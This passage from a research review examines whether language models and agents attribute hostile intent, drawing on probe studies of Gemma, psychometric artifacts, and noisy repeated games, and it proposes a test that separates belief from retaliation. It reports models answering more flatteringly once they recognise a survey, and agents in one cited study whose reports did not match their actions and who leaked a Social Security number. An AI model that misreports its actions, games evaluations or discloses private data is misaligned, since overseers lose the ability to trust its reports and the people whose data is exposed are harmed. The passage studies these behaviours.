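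Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues raised Gemma's rate of attributing malice to between 55 and 93%. With an equally long sentence about moving an armchair, the rate stayed at 0 to 7%. Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but it rarely does so unless the story gives a reason. Nobody tested people on the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether they would attribute malice as often. A grudge makes malice more likely but doesn't prove it, so 93% may be too high.

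The comparison with people is also a little uneven. People could write what they liked, while Gemma had to continue a given sentence. The researchers kept only the first sentence of its answer, which left less room for a second, less flattering motive. Another language model then sorted all the answers by motive. Its percentages for the human answers correlated at .91 with the published percentages from human coders, though it classified answers as duty more often than the coders did.

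The format seems to matter for duty too. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated duty as a motive at least about as highly as people did. In the free explanations, when Stephan reported the matter internally or to the authorities, Gemma named duty in only 35% of completions, compared with 72 to 74% of human answers. The stories differ, and "he wanted to" may lead more naturally to "protect the customers" than to "do his duty". Still, using only one of the two formats would give the wrong idea of how Gemma differs from people, much as Milich and Dodge's clinic boys looked biased only on the open question.

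### Comparing internal readings with stated ratings

A model may give low ratings for malice either because it doesn't detect malice in the story or because it learned in training not to report it. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its internal activity to find out which explanation applies.

Gemma processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen so that the sum is high for texts with some property and low for others. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They then took two measurements just before Gemma rated a statement about Dr Bauer. The internal reading was the probe's value, and the stated rating was the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the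 probability Gemma gave each one. For example, if Gemma gave 1 a probability of 70% and 2 a probability of 30%, the rating was 1.3.

To compare the two, they put both on a common scale:

index = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive).

They treated duty as the opposite of the wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. An index of 1 means the reading is as high as for texts that state the motive outright.

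| Motive | Compliance office: internal | Compliance office: stated | Authorities: internal | Authorities: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's stated ratings for duty and concern are far above the internal readings. It even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people described in the text as having acted out of duty. For self-interest and the wish to harm, both are close to zero. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little malice and reports this accurately, but exaggerates duty and concern in its answers.

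A low internal reading would mean nothing if the probe couldn't detect malice, so the probe was tested. When the story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Adding a grudge to the story raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the stated rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest did worse. When the story made the two doctors rivals for a position, the stated rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. This probe may therefore miss motives that a story only implies.

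The evidence against suppressed malice is also weaker than it first looks. The stated ratings for the wish to harm are 0.12 and 0.15 below the internal readings, as one would expect if Gemma were suppressing malice. The 95% intervals for these differences run from −0.12 to 0.06 and from −0.15 to 0.06, so each estimate lies at the edge of its interval. Estimates normally lie well inside, which suggests that the resampling used to compute the intervals pulled the differences toward zero. On the six-point scale, the differences are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is not trivial compared with the gap of 0.47 to 0.97 points between Gemma and people. Gemma may therefore suppress a little malice, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

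Wu and Shi also changed the internal numbers directly. When they shifted these numbers most of the way from the texts about duty toward the texts about harm, Gemma's average rating of the wish to harm rose to the human level, and its rating of self-interest rose almost to the human level. Its exaggeration of concern for others grew from 0.53 to 0.78 points. The shift clearly affects Gemma's answers about malice, but also its answers about other motives.

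All of this concerns a single model. The Claude models gave similar ratings but could have produced them in a different way, and outsiders can't inspect their internal numbers to check.

Probes could also help separate the judgments that the AIHQ's blame score combines. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate probes for several reasons to blame someone, such as intention, foreknowledge and control. Researchers could use similar probes to check whether a model that blames someone for a bump also represents the bump as deliberate.

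### Ambiguous acts toward the narrator

The nearest equivalent to provocation stories for models is a set of 604 short accounts in which a narrator describes another person's ambiguous behavior toward them. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, asked eight models to list as many plausible explanations as they could for the behavior in each account. On average, 9.7% of the explanations were negative toward the narrator (involving rejection, hostility, blame or a low opinion) and 18.2% were positive. The negative share ranged from 4.9% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 16.7% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

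Many more explanations (30.5%) were negative in some way, such as that the other person was having a bad day. When the narrator first described symptoms of depression, this figure rose to 38.9%, but the share that was negative toward the narrator fell slightly, to 9.2%. The AIHQ has trouble distinguishing general gloom from suspicion in people.

These percentages measure the share of listed explanations that are negative, not the rate of hostile attribution. A model that lists one hostile explanation in ten to be thorough scores 10%, even if it calls that explanation very unlikely. The negative category also includes mild criticism, and no people did the task for comparison.

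Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, tested models with the Violent Behavior Vignette Questionnaire, a provocation test made for people that covers only how respondents would react. It describes ten everyday conflicts and offers ten responses to each, from ignoring the other person to hitting them. Every model chose the most passive responses throughout, so the answers couldn't distinguish one model from another.

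Myers and Gao then calculated the probability each model assigned to short passages describing a pacifist, a nonviolent and a violent response. The violent passage was the most probable 77% of the time for one version of DeepSeek and 13% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. A passage's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so these results don't establish the hidden violent tendencies that Myers and Gao infer. Comparing the same passages after a story without conflict would show how much the provocation contributes.

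### Favorable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that the older models GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 described themselves flatteringly on personality tests. The larger and newer models among them did so more. Rewording the questions made little difference, so the models weren't just repeating memorized answers.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research in which models avoided less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when asked indirectly. This resembles impression management in people, although the models may simply have learned one way of describing themselves and another of discussing concrete situations.

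One remedy is to make respondents choose between answers that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs 60 personality statements so that the two in each pair concern different traits but are about equally desirable. A test of hostile attribution could similarly offer two unflattering explanations, such as "She wanted to embarrass you" and "She is too self-absorbed to notice you". A bias toward nice-sounding answers would not then lead a model to prefer the second.

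A bias toward socially desirable answers could also make a model describe other people too favorably. Gemma's inflated ratings of Dr Bauer's duty and concern would fit this explanation, but tests of how models describe themselves don't show whether the same bias caused them.

### Leaning toward one end of the scale

Models, like people, may also favor high or low numbers whatever the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured this tendency in 56 models, using tests of personality and willingness to take risks. Their method requires items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool".

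Let m be the middle of the scale, θ the respondent's true position on the trait, and b a constant lean toward high or low numbers. Apart from random error, the average answers to the two kinds of item are

forward items: F = θ + b

reversed items: R = 2m − θ + b.

Adding and subtracting these gives

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m.

Suppose two models answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and both average 4 on the items about worrying. If the first also averages 4 on the items about keeping cool, its θ is 3, in the middle of the scale, and its b is +1. If the second averages 2 on those items, its θ is 4 and its b is 0, so only the second model's answers describe a worrier.

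F and R correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively when they differ mainly in the lean. If the correlation is ρ, the lean accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the stable differences between respondents. For worrying, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the models, so the lean accounted for 9% of the differences among people and 84% among models. Across five personality traits, its share was 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

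These shares describe differences between models, so if developers had trained all their models to be equally calm, the shares would be high even if the lean were small. But the leans weren't small. On a common scale from 0 to 1, forward and reversed items gave noticeably different profiles even for leading models, and the difference was larger for open-weight models than for the ten proprietary ones. On two of the five traits, the proprietary models leaned no more than the median person.

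The tendency to favor one end of the scale strongly affects alpha, a measure of how well a test's items agree. The models' alphas were between .85 and .96 on tests where nearly all items point the same way, but on balanced tests the items hardly correlated. Across 29 tests, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −.95 with how well the items agreed. A model that tends to choose high numbers would therefore appear hostile, and very consistently so, on the AIHQ or on a version of the WSAP-Hostility with only hostile words. To check for this, researchers could add a question about how likely it is that the act was an accident.

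A preference for high or low numbers can't explain the main result for the whistleblower, however. When Dr Bauer went to the authorities or the newspaper, Gemma rated duty and concern higher than people did, and self-interest and malice lower. Such a preference would have moved all four ratings in the same direction.

### Published tests and recognizable questions

A model may have been trained on a test, its scoring rules and the usual results before anyone gives it the test. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models for knowledge of four popular questionnaires. The models averaged .94 out of 1 at identifying which trait an item measured. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers would miss by about 1.7 on a five-point scale.

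This shows that models can fake these tests, but it doesn't show that they have memorized them, because anyone who understands the word "reserved" can guess that it has to do with extraversion. When the models were asked to reproduce an item from its number alone, their attempts were on average no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would be. GPT-5 did better and also filled in the missing key word in 79% of items, so some models seem to remember a good deal.

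The AIHQ's vignettes and scoring rules are also in print, so newer models may well have been trained on them. New vignettes would prevent a model from recalling the originals, but they wouldn't hide the purpose of the test. In the 2024 study of flattering answers, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time after only five questions. Telling models they were taking such a survey made their answers more flattering. The aim of a question about whether a stranger bumped into you deliberately is at least as easy to recognize.

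### Wording, repetition and personas

*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had three models from early 2025 interpret ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold. The models often developed the suspicion or hope already in the question into a fuller story. This happened in 13 of 36 answers when the narrator spoke in the first person, and in 7 of 36 when the question was about somebody else. The difference could be chance, and only one person coded the answers, but it is another reason not to assume that a model judges a provocation against "you" as it judges one against Dr Bauer.

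Models also change their answers when asked again. Fong and colleagues scripted conversations in which the narrator kept returning to the same event without adding any facts. By the fourth message, the models gave more favorable and more certain accounts of how the other person saw the narrator. Their answers were less favorable and less certain when they received the same final question without the earlier messages. A researcher who puts all the vignettes and follow-up questions into one conversation may therefore get different scores from one who starts a new conversation each time.

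The 2025 review reports that the same model can also get noticeably different scores in different languages, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to translation.

Researchers often give a model a persona to make its answers more varied or more human. Myers and Gao told models to answer as people of different ages and races from different American counties. The models gave violent responses a lower probability when answering as 15-year-olds than as adults, the opposite of what criminologists would expect. Results like this show what a model associates with teenagers, or how it treats them, but not how it behaves without a persona.

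### What reliability means when the respondent is a model

Alpha depends on the population that takes the test, and one model answering 200 times isn't a population of 200 people. An alpha calculated from its repeated answers can be misleadingly high or low.

If a model answers each AIHQ vignette many times, always in a fresh conversation, its answers to different vignettes are uncorrelated across repetitions. Cronbach's alpha is then about 0, even if the model's average for each vignette is very stable. If researchers remove all randomness from the answers, every repetition is identical, so the total score has no variance and alpha is undefined. If they put all the vignettes into one conversation, the model's earlier answers may influence its later ones and make them more consistent, which raises alpha for a reason unrelated to hostility.

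Personas don't solve this problem. Gemma's 200 invented respondents gave nearly the same ratings as an earlier set of 20. That makes the averages precise, but the personas hardly differed from one another, unlike the people they were supposed to represent.

Alpha makes sense if the population consists of different models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each, but weighted the repetitions so that each model counted once. With 25 respondents, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, compared with about .07 if all 750 repetitions were treated as independent respondents.

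Even 25 models aren't fully independent, because some come from the same developer. Contreras found five groups of items that models answered consistently, with alphas of at least .93. Leaving out one developer's models usually changed little, but without the four from OpenAI, the group of items about disclaimers and unrequested offers of help no longer had good internal consistency. Researchers who report reliability for models therefore need to list the models they tested.

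Often the aim is to describe one model, not to rank several. In that case it is more useful to know how much its average would change with different stories and repetitions. Suppose its typical rating varies between stories with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its ratings of the same story vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.5. With k stories and n repetitions of each, the standard error of its average is

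√(1² / k + 0.5² / (k × n)).

Repeating the same stories takes little effort, but it can't make up for having too few of them. Asking a model about five stories once each gives a standard error of 0.50. Asking about each of them 30 times lowers it only to 0.45, while asking about 50 different stories once each lowers it to 0.16.

Test-retest reliability also means something different for a language model. A model with fixed weights doesn't change between sessions or remember earlier ones, so a second test two weeks later only adds more repetitions. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, a low correlation may mean that the two tests measured different models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeated seven tests five times with each of nine models in English and Chinese. Such a design can show whether a pattern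 of answers is reproducible, but the paper points out that reproducibility is not evidence of a psychological state behind the answers.

### New tests or human ones

Some researchers want to replace tests designed for humans altogether. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) argues that giving a human questionnaire to a model assumes that the model has the trait being tested and that the questions measure it as they do in people. A model will produce a number for "How angry would you be?" whether or not anything in it corresponds to anger. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends tests that are closer to what models do in practice.

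Contreras wrote test items for language models about habits such as refusing harmless requests. The items gave consistent scores but, apart from a possible link for wordiness, hardly predicted how the models behaved. Direct statements about a habit and short scenarios about the same habit ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. Writing items for models avoids questions about parties and spilled coffee, but it doesn't make a model's descriptions of itself accurate.

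Some evidence suggests that questionnaire items written for people can detect a suspicious tendency in a model. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained copies of the same model to choose different responses to everyday situations, such as a neighbor looking at your house, and then gave the copies a questionnaire on paranoia. The copy trained on suspicious choices gave paranoid answers a probability of 92%, compared with 15% for the copy trained on healthy choices and 36% for the one trained on random choices.

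However, a copy trained on generally negative choices reached 66%, so a high score could reflect general negativity as well as suspicion. The training was also strong and quite similar to the test, since both involved choosing numbered answers about other people's intentions. Differences between ordinary models are probably smaller and harder to detect.

The best reason to keep items written for people is that they allow comparison with people. Wu and Shi found that models saw less malice than people did, a comparison they could make only because both had rated the same statements about the same story. A test designed only for models could rank them from most to least suspicious, but couldn't show whether even the most suspicious one saw more hostility than an ordinary person would. The comparison still requires that the questions mean much the same to models and people, which nobody has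 shown for hostile attribution.

Researchers could write new stories about ambiguous events that make sense for a model, such as a co-worker overwriting a shared file, add stories of clear accidents and clear sabotage, and give them all to people and models in the same format. The stories would be absent from older training data, and the clear cases would show whether a model that rarely attributes malice interprets ambiguous events charitably or fails to recognize malice.

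## Testing AI agents' readings of intent against their actions

In the virtual classroom study, many more boys responded aggressively to a provocation than said they would when they heard a matching story. A language model's answers could also be misleading about its actions. It might explain every mishap charitably but still retaliate against another agent, or describe every mishap as malicious but do nothing about it.

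### When answers change and choices don't

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models personalities at five levels, from fair-minded to ruthlessly selfish, and had them play the game. Proposers could split €40 evenly or keep €32. They chose the even split 91% of the time at the least selfish level and 17% of the time at the most selfish.

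Responders always faced the €32 to €8 split and had to justify their decision. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of justifications at the least selfish level and 9% at the most selfish, and responders' language shifted as much as proposers' did. Responders' choices did not follow the same trend, as they accepted 69% of offers at the least selfish level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the most selfish.

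Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed the models' reasoning but not their behavior. The gap between the two may be smaller than it looks. A fair-minded responder can accept €8 because rejecting it hurts both players, and a selfish one because €8 is better than nothing, so different reasons can lead to the same choice. The averages also hide differences between models. Five models accepted every offer, while others became more or less accepting as the personality changed, and these shifts partly canceled out. When the prompt spelled out what each personality meant for the payoffs, responders' choices changed much more.

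Questionnaires don't seem to predict models' behavior well either. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. Telling the models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores a lot but hardly affected how often they gave in.

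However, the researchers analyzed each model separately, so they mostly compared a model with itself under different prompts and settings. Such differences are small and hard to relate to other measures. Contreras compared 25 models with one another, and the models' descriptions of their own habits still predicted little of what they did.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suggest a reason. Questionnaire items contain words that give away what they measure, while everyday requests from users contain fewer such clues. The eight models tested answered the questionnaires in socially desirable ways. Giving the models an age, gender or other background changed their questionnaire answers much as one would expect from people, but didn't change how they were likely to respond to everyday requests.

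### A game with a known cause

None of these studies measured hostile attribution, and none of their tasks had a right answer about somebody's intent. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with accidental moves does have one. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but over many rounds two cooperators do better than two defectors. Researchers can add noise by having a computer flip some moves at random, so that a player who chose to cooperate sometimes defects by accident.

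The puddle story leaves open whether John meant to bump you. In the game, the computer records both what each player chose and what happened, so every defection has a known cause, even if the other player can't see it.

Suppose a partner intends to defect in 5% of rounds and the computer flips 10% of all moves. In 1,000 rounds, the partner will intend about 50 defections, and 45 of them will go through. It will intend to cooperate about 950 times, and the computer will turn 95 of those moves into defections. The other player therefore sees 140 defections, and

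probability that a defection was intended = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

An agent that knows both rates should give this answer. An agent that answers 70% sees too much intent, and one that answers 10% sees too little. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) derive the general rule that a defection is more likely deliberate than accidental only if the partner intends to defect more often than the computer flips moves.

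The 32% assumes that the partner decides afresh in every round. Suppose instead that 5% of partners always intend to defect and the rest always intend to cooperate. One defection still gives 32%, but two in a row give 81%, because each defection multiplies the odds by nine. Unless the researchers specify whether partners decide afresh or have fixed intentions, they could mistake a reasonable difference in assumptions for a bias.

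Retaliation is harder to compare with the 32%, because an agent with accurate beliefs need not retaliate 32% of the time. At that probability, it should never retaliate if punishing an accident is as bad as overlooking a deliberate defection, but should always retaliate if overlooking the defection is more than about 2.1 times as bad.

Researchers can still estimate what an agent's actions imply about its beliefs if they sometimes reveal the partner's choice:

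implied probability = (retaliation when the cause is hidden − retaliation after known accidents) / (retaliation after known intent − retaliation after known accidents).

If an agent retaliates 60% of the time when the cause is hidden, 10% after known accidents and 90% after known intent, its implied probability of intent is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 63%, nearly twice the correct figure. This estimate is valid only if the agent retaliates in proportion to its suspicion. If it instead retaliates whenever its suspicion passes some threshold, the estimate will be 0% or 100%.

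Even a deliberate defection isn't necessarily hostile. The defector gets 5 points instead of 3 and may not care what happens to the other player, like the man who spills your coffee because he is thinking only about the meeting.

### Language models in noisy games

Most experiments with language models in such games record the models' moves but not their beliefs. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 mostly kept defecting after a partner had defected once. When the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. GPT-4 may have read the defection as an accident, or taken the warning about mistakes as a hint to be forgiving.

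*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a larger test. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, the computer flipped 10% of moves. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated evolution in groups of 12 players, in which successful types spread until one took over.

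When the three types started out equally common, aggressive strategies took over in an average of 13% of runs without noise and 29% with it. The share rose for all four models and all three ways of prompting them. Noise seems mainly to have removed the advantage of cooperating rather than given aggression an advantage. If all strategies were equally good, the aggressive ones would take over in 33% of runs, close to the 29% seen with noise. When they made up two-thirds of the group at the start, they took over in 65% of noisy runs, again close to the 67% expected by chance.

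These matches also can't show how the models read intent, because the models made no decisions during play. A program that answers every defection with a defection does so regardless of why its partner defected.

The models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) did choose their own moves. When the tournament always included a player that moved at random, the models more often forgave partners who had defected while they cooperated. OpenAI's model cooperated in the next round 23.4% of the time, up from 15.5%, and Gemini 11.0% of the time, up from 3.4%. A random player doesn't respond to forgiveness, so the best response to it is always to defect, and the increase in forgiveness may not reflect a better understanding of accidents.

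*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to measuring a hostile reading. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 noise-free games of 30 rounds each against five kinds of programmed opponent. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers measured how it classified its opponent and which move it favored.

One opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The model misidentified this opponent's strategy in almost half of the rounds against it. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and became more likely to defect itself.

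The model resembles a boy who starts fights and then thinks that everyone is against him. But it had access to only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections, tit-for-tat looks the same as a player that always defects. The only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see how the opponent responds. The experiment also shows that moves are a poor guide to beliefs, because the model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, yet gave the best move an average probability of 87%.

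A model's stated answer can also differ from the information it holds internally. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card or strategy. In four of five comparisons, probes of the models' internal activity were more accurate than the models' own answers. The models also used this information poorly, since choosing the best move given what the probes found would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games.

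Agents that read intent accurately can still fail to cooperate. Mahadew and Shock simulated agents, not based on language models, that inferred whether a partner had meant to defect. When the computer flipped 5% of moves, pairs of these agents cooperated more than pairs that treated every move as intended. Between 10% and 15%, their cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds. Accidental defections led to deliberate retaliation, which gave each agent good reason to expect more. This didn't happen against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes. A test of how an agent reads intent should therefore use a partner programmed with a fixed rule, not a second agent that also infers intent.

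### Punishment without a hostile reading

People sometimes punish harm that they know was accidental. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing which of three dice to roll. One die usually gave this player everything, one usually split the money evenly, and one usually gave it all to the second player. The second player could then raise or lower the first player's payoff by up to $9, at no personal cost.

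A selfish outcome lowered this response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while the first player's choice of the selfish die over the fair one lowered it by only $1.47. Eleven of the 30 responders reacted to the outcome alone. Some of them may have wanted to even out the money, since selfish outcomes drew a worse response even when the first player had no choice of die. Their punishment is not evidence that they perceived malice.

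People pay more attention to intent when they have to keep dealing with each other. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer reversed one move in eight. When players could see their partner's intended move, they cooperated about as much as in games without errors, and more than two-thirds used strategies that ignored the accidental outcomes. But when cooperation paid little, about 15% still punished accidental defections.

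Some models punish for reasons even less related to hostility. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone and can then pay to fine one another. The models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tended to fine the players who had contributed the most. The models did this from the start, before anyone could have wronged them, and their fines were not revenge for fines they had received.

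A model can also retaliate consistently without any bias. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and about 4.5% of the time after a defection. These games had no noise, so every defection was deliberate and the model had no accidental ones to misread as hostile.

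Friendly words don't rule out retaliation either. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents how a round had ended, then recorded separately whether each apologized, what reason it gave and what it did next. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. In 30 games with no other history, one Mistral agent had cooperated and the other had defected. Both agents apologized every time, including the one that had cooperated, and then both defected.

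### A test that keeps belief and action apart

None of these experiments compared a model's stated probability of intent and its retaliation with the correct probability. A test could do so as follows.

The agent works for many rounds with a programmed partner. In each round, the partner either helps, which gives the agent 3 points, or does damage, which takes 3 points from the agent and 1 from the partner. The partner gains nothing from doing damage, so choosing it is better evidence of malice than defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The partner chooses damage 5% of the time, whatever the agent does, and the computer switches 10% of moves to the opposite action. The agent knows all of this.

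The agent then loses the same 3 points in matched versions that differ in what it learns about the cause: that the partner chose damage, that the partner chose to help and the computer flipped the move, or nothing. Because the first two are easy, other versions should give partial evidence, such as a log of the partner's choice that is accurate 70% of the time. If the log shows that the partner chose damage, the correct probability of intent rises from 32% to 52.5%. If it shows that the partner chose to help, the probability falls to 17%. An agent that answers 60% every time is ignoring the evidence, while one that is always 20 percentage points too high is using the evidence but leaning toward hostility. With enough cases, researchers can also calculate sensitivity and criterion.

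Researchers should vary the wording and roles independently of the cause of the damage. The partner could be a person, a copy of the same model or another company's model, and the damage could be lost points or an overwritten file. In some versions, the agent should watch someone else suffer the loss, because aggressive boys were more suspicious than other boys only when they were the victims.

Researchers can record an agent's judgment and action separately by copying its whole history up to the damage, which is impossible with people. They can ask one copy how likely it is that the partner meant harm and let another make its next move, so that neither response influences the other. A third copy could do both, which would show whether stating a suspicion makes the agent more likely to act on it. Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt affected models' moves more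 than beliefs left implicit.

The researchers should also keep what the agent chose separate from what the computer carried out. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a program inverted the actions of some language model agents, and average payoffs dropped. Part of the drop came directly from the inversion and would have happened even if no agent had changed its choices.

The agent should be able to retaliate, continue as before, ask what happened or switch to another partner. *To Punish or to Leave* predicted that people consider both outcome and intent when they punish, but only intent when they choose partners. If AI agents do the same, switching partners would be a better sign than retaliation that an agent inferred hostile intent.

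The table shows four invented agents with different combinations of belief and action.

| Agent | Stated probability of intent, cause hidden | Retaliates, cause hidden | Retaliates, known accident | Retaliates, known intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 75% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| C | 32% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| D | 75% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

A judges intent accurately and gives its partner the benefit of the doubt. B sees too much hostility and retaliates because of it. C judges intent as well as A does but retaliates after almost any loss, so correcting its beliefs would not make it more peaceful. D is as suspicious as B but rarely retaliates. A test that measured only judgments of intent would give B and D the same score, and one that counted retaliation only when the cause of the loss was hidden would hardly distinguish B from C.

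The scenarios should be new, since models may recognize published tests. A model may also recognize the 32% problem as a textbook probability exercise and solve it correctly, but not use the answer when it acts. So some versions should leave out the two rates and have the agent estimate them from a record of earlier rounds.

Finally, the researchers should write down a prediction about behavior before collecting the data. For example, if the computer flips 20% of moves instead of 10%, the correct probability of intent falls from 32% to 17%. An agent that retaliates because it suspects intent should then retaliate less, while C should hardly change. The researchers could also predict behavior in a different task, for example that the agents that state the highest probabilities will also be the quickest to lock a co-worker out of a shared file after an unexplained change. Measuring a retaliation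 rate near 32% to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 independent runs, preferably spread over many scenarios.

### From games to deployed work

Even if stated suspicion and retaliation were correlated, the suspicion might not cause the retaliation. Researchers can test this by changing what an agent believes. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 language model agents in a simulated town into two groups and repeatedly inserted statements into their context, such as that they felt physically threatened by the other group. Hostile actions increased, so a belief about a threat can drive what an agent does. But because the researchers supplied the belief, the experiment can't show how readily the agents would have formed it themselves.

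The test also can't fully separate suspicion from caution. Suppose an agent retaliates when the correct probability of hostility is 32%, and it won't give a usable estimate. It may overestimate hostility, or it may judge the probability correctly but consider it very harmful to overlook malice. Changing the points at stake would help, since that should affect a cautious agent's threshold for retaliating but not a suspicious agent's estimate of hostility. But an agent may also weigh things that the points leave out, such as its instructions or its reputation.

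Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

Transfer to deployed work is even less certain. A game gives the agent a few labeled moves with known payoffs, but at work it may have to notice that something went wrong, find out who did it and decide whether reverting a colleague's change is a repair or an attack. Small differences in a request can also matter a great deal. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked directly, but forwarded a whole email thread that contained it. The same study found that agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so researchers would need to check a deployed agent's action logs rather than rely on its account.

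The equivalents of the 5% and the 10% are also unknown for deployed work, so researchers can't tell whether an agent that blocks a co-worker for overwriting its file is too suspicious. A company could estimate how often such overwrites are deliberate by investigating a random sample of incidents. Where sabotage is rare, it might have to investigate hundreds of incidents to find a handful of deliberate ones.
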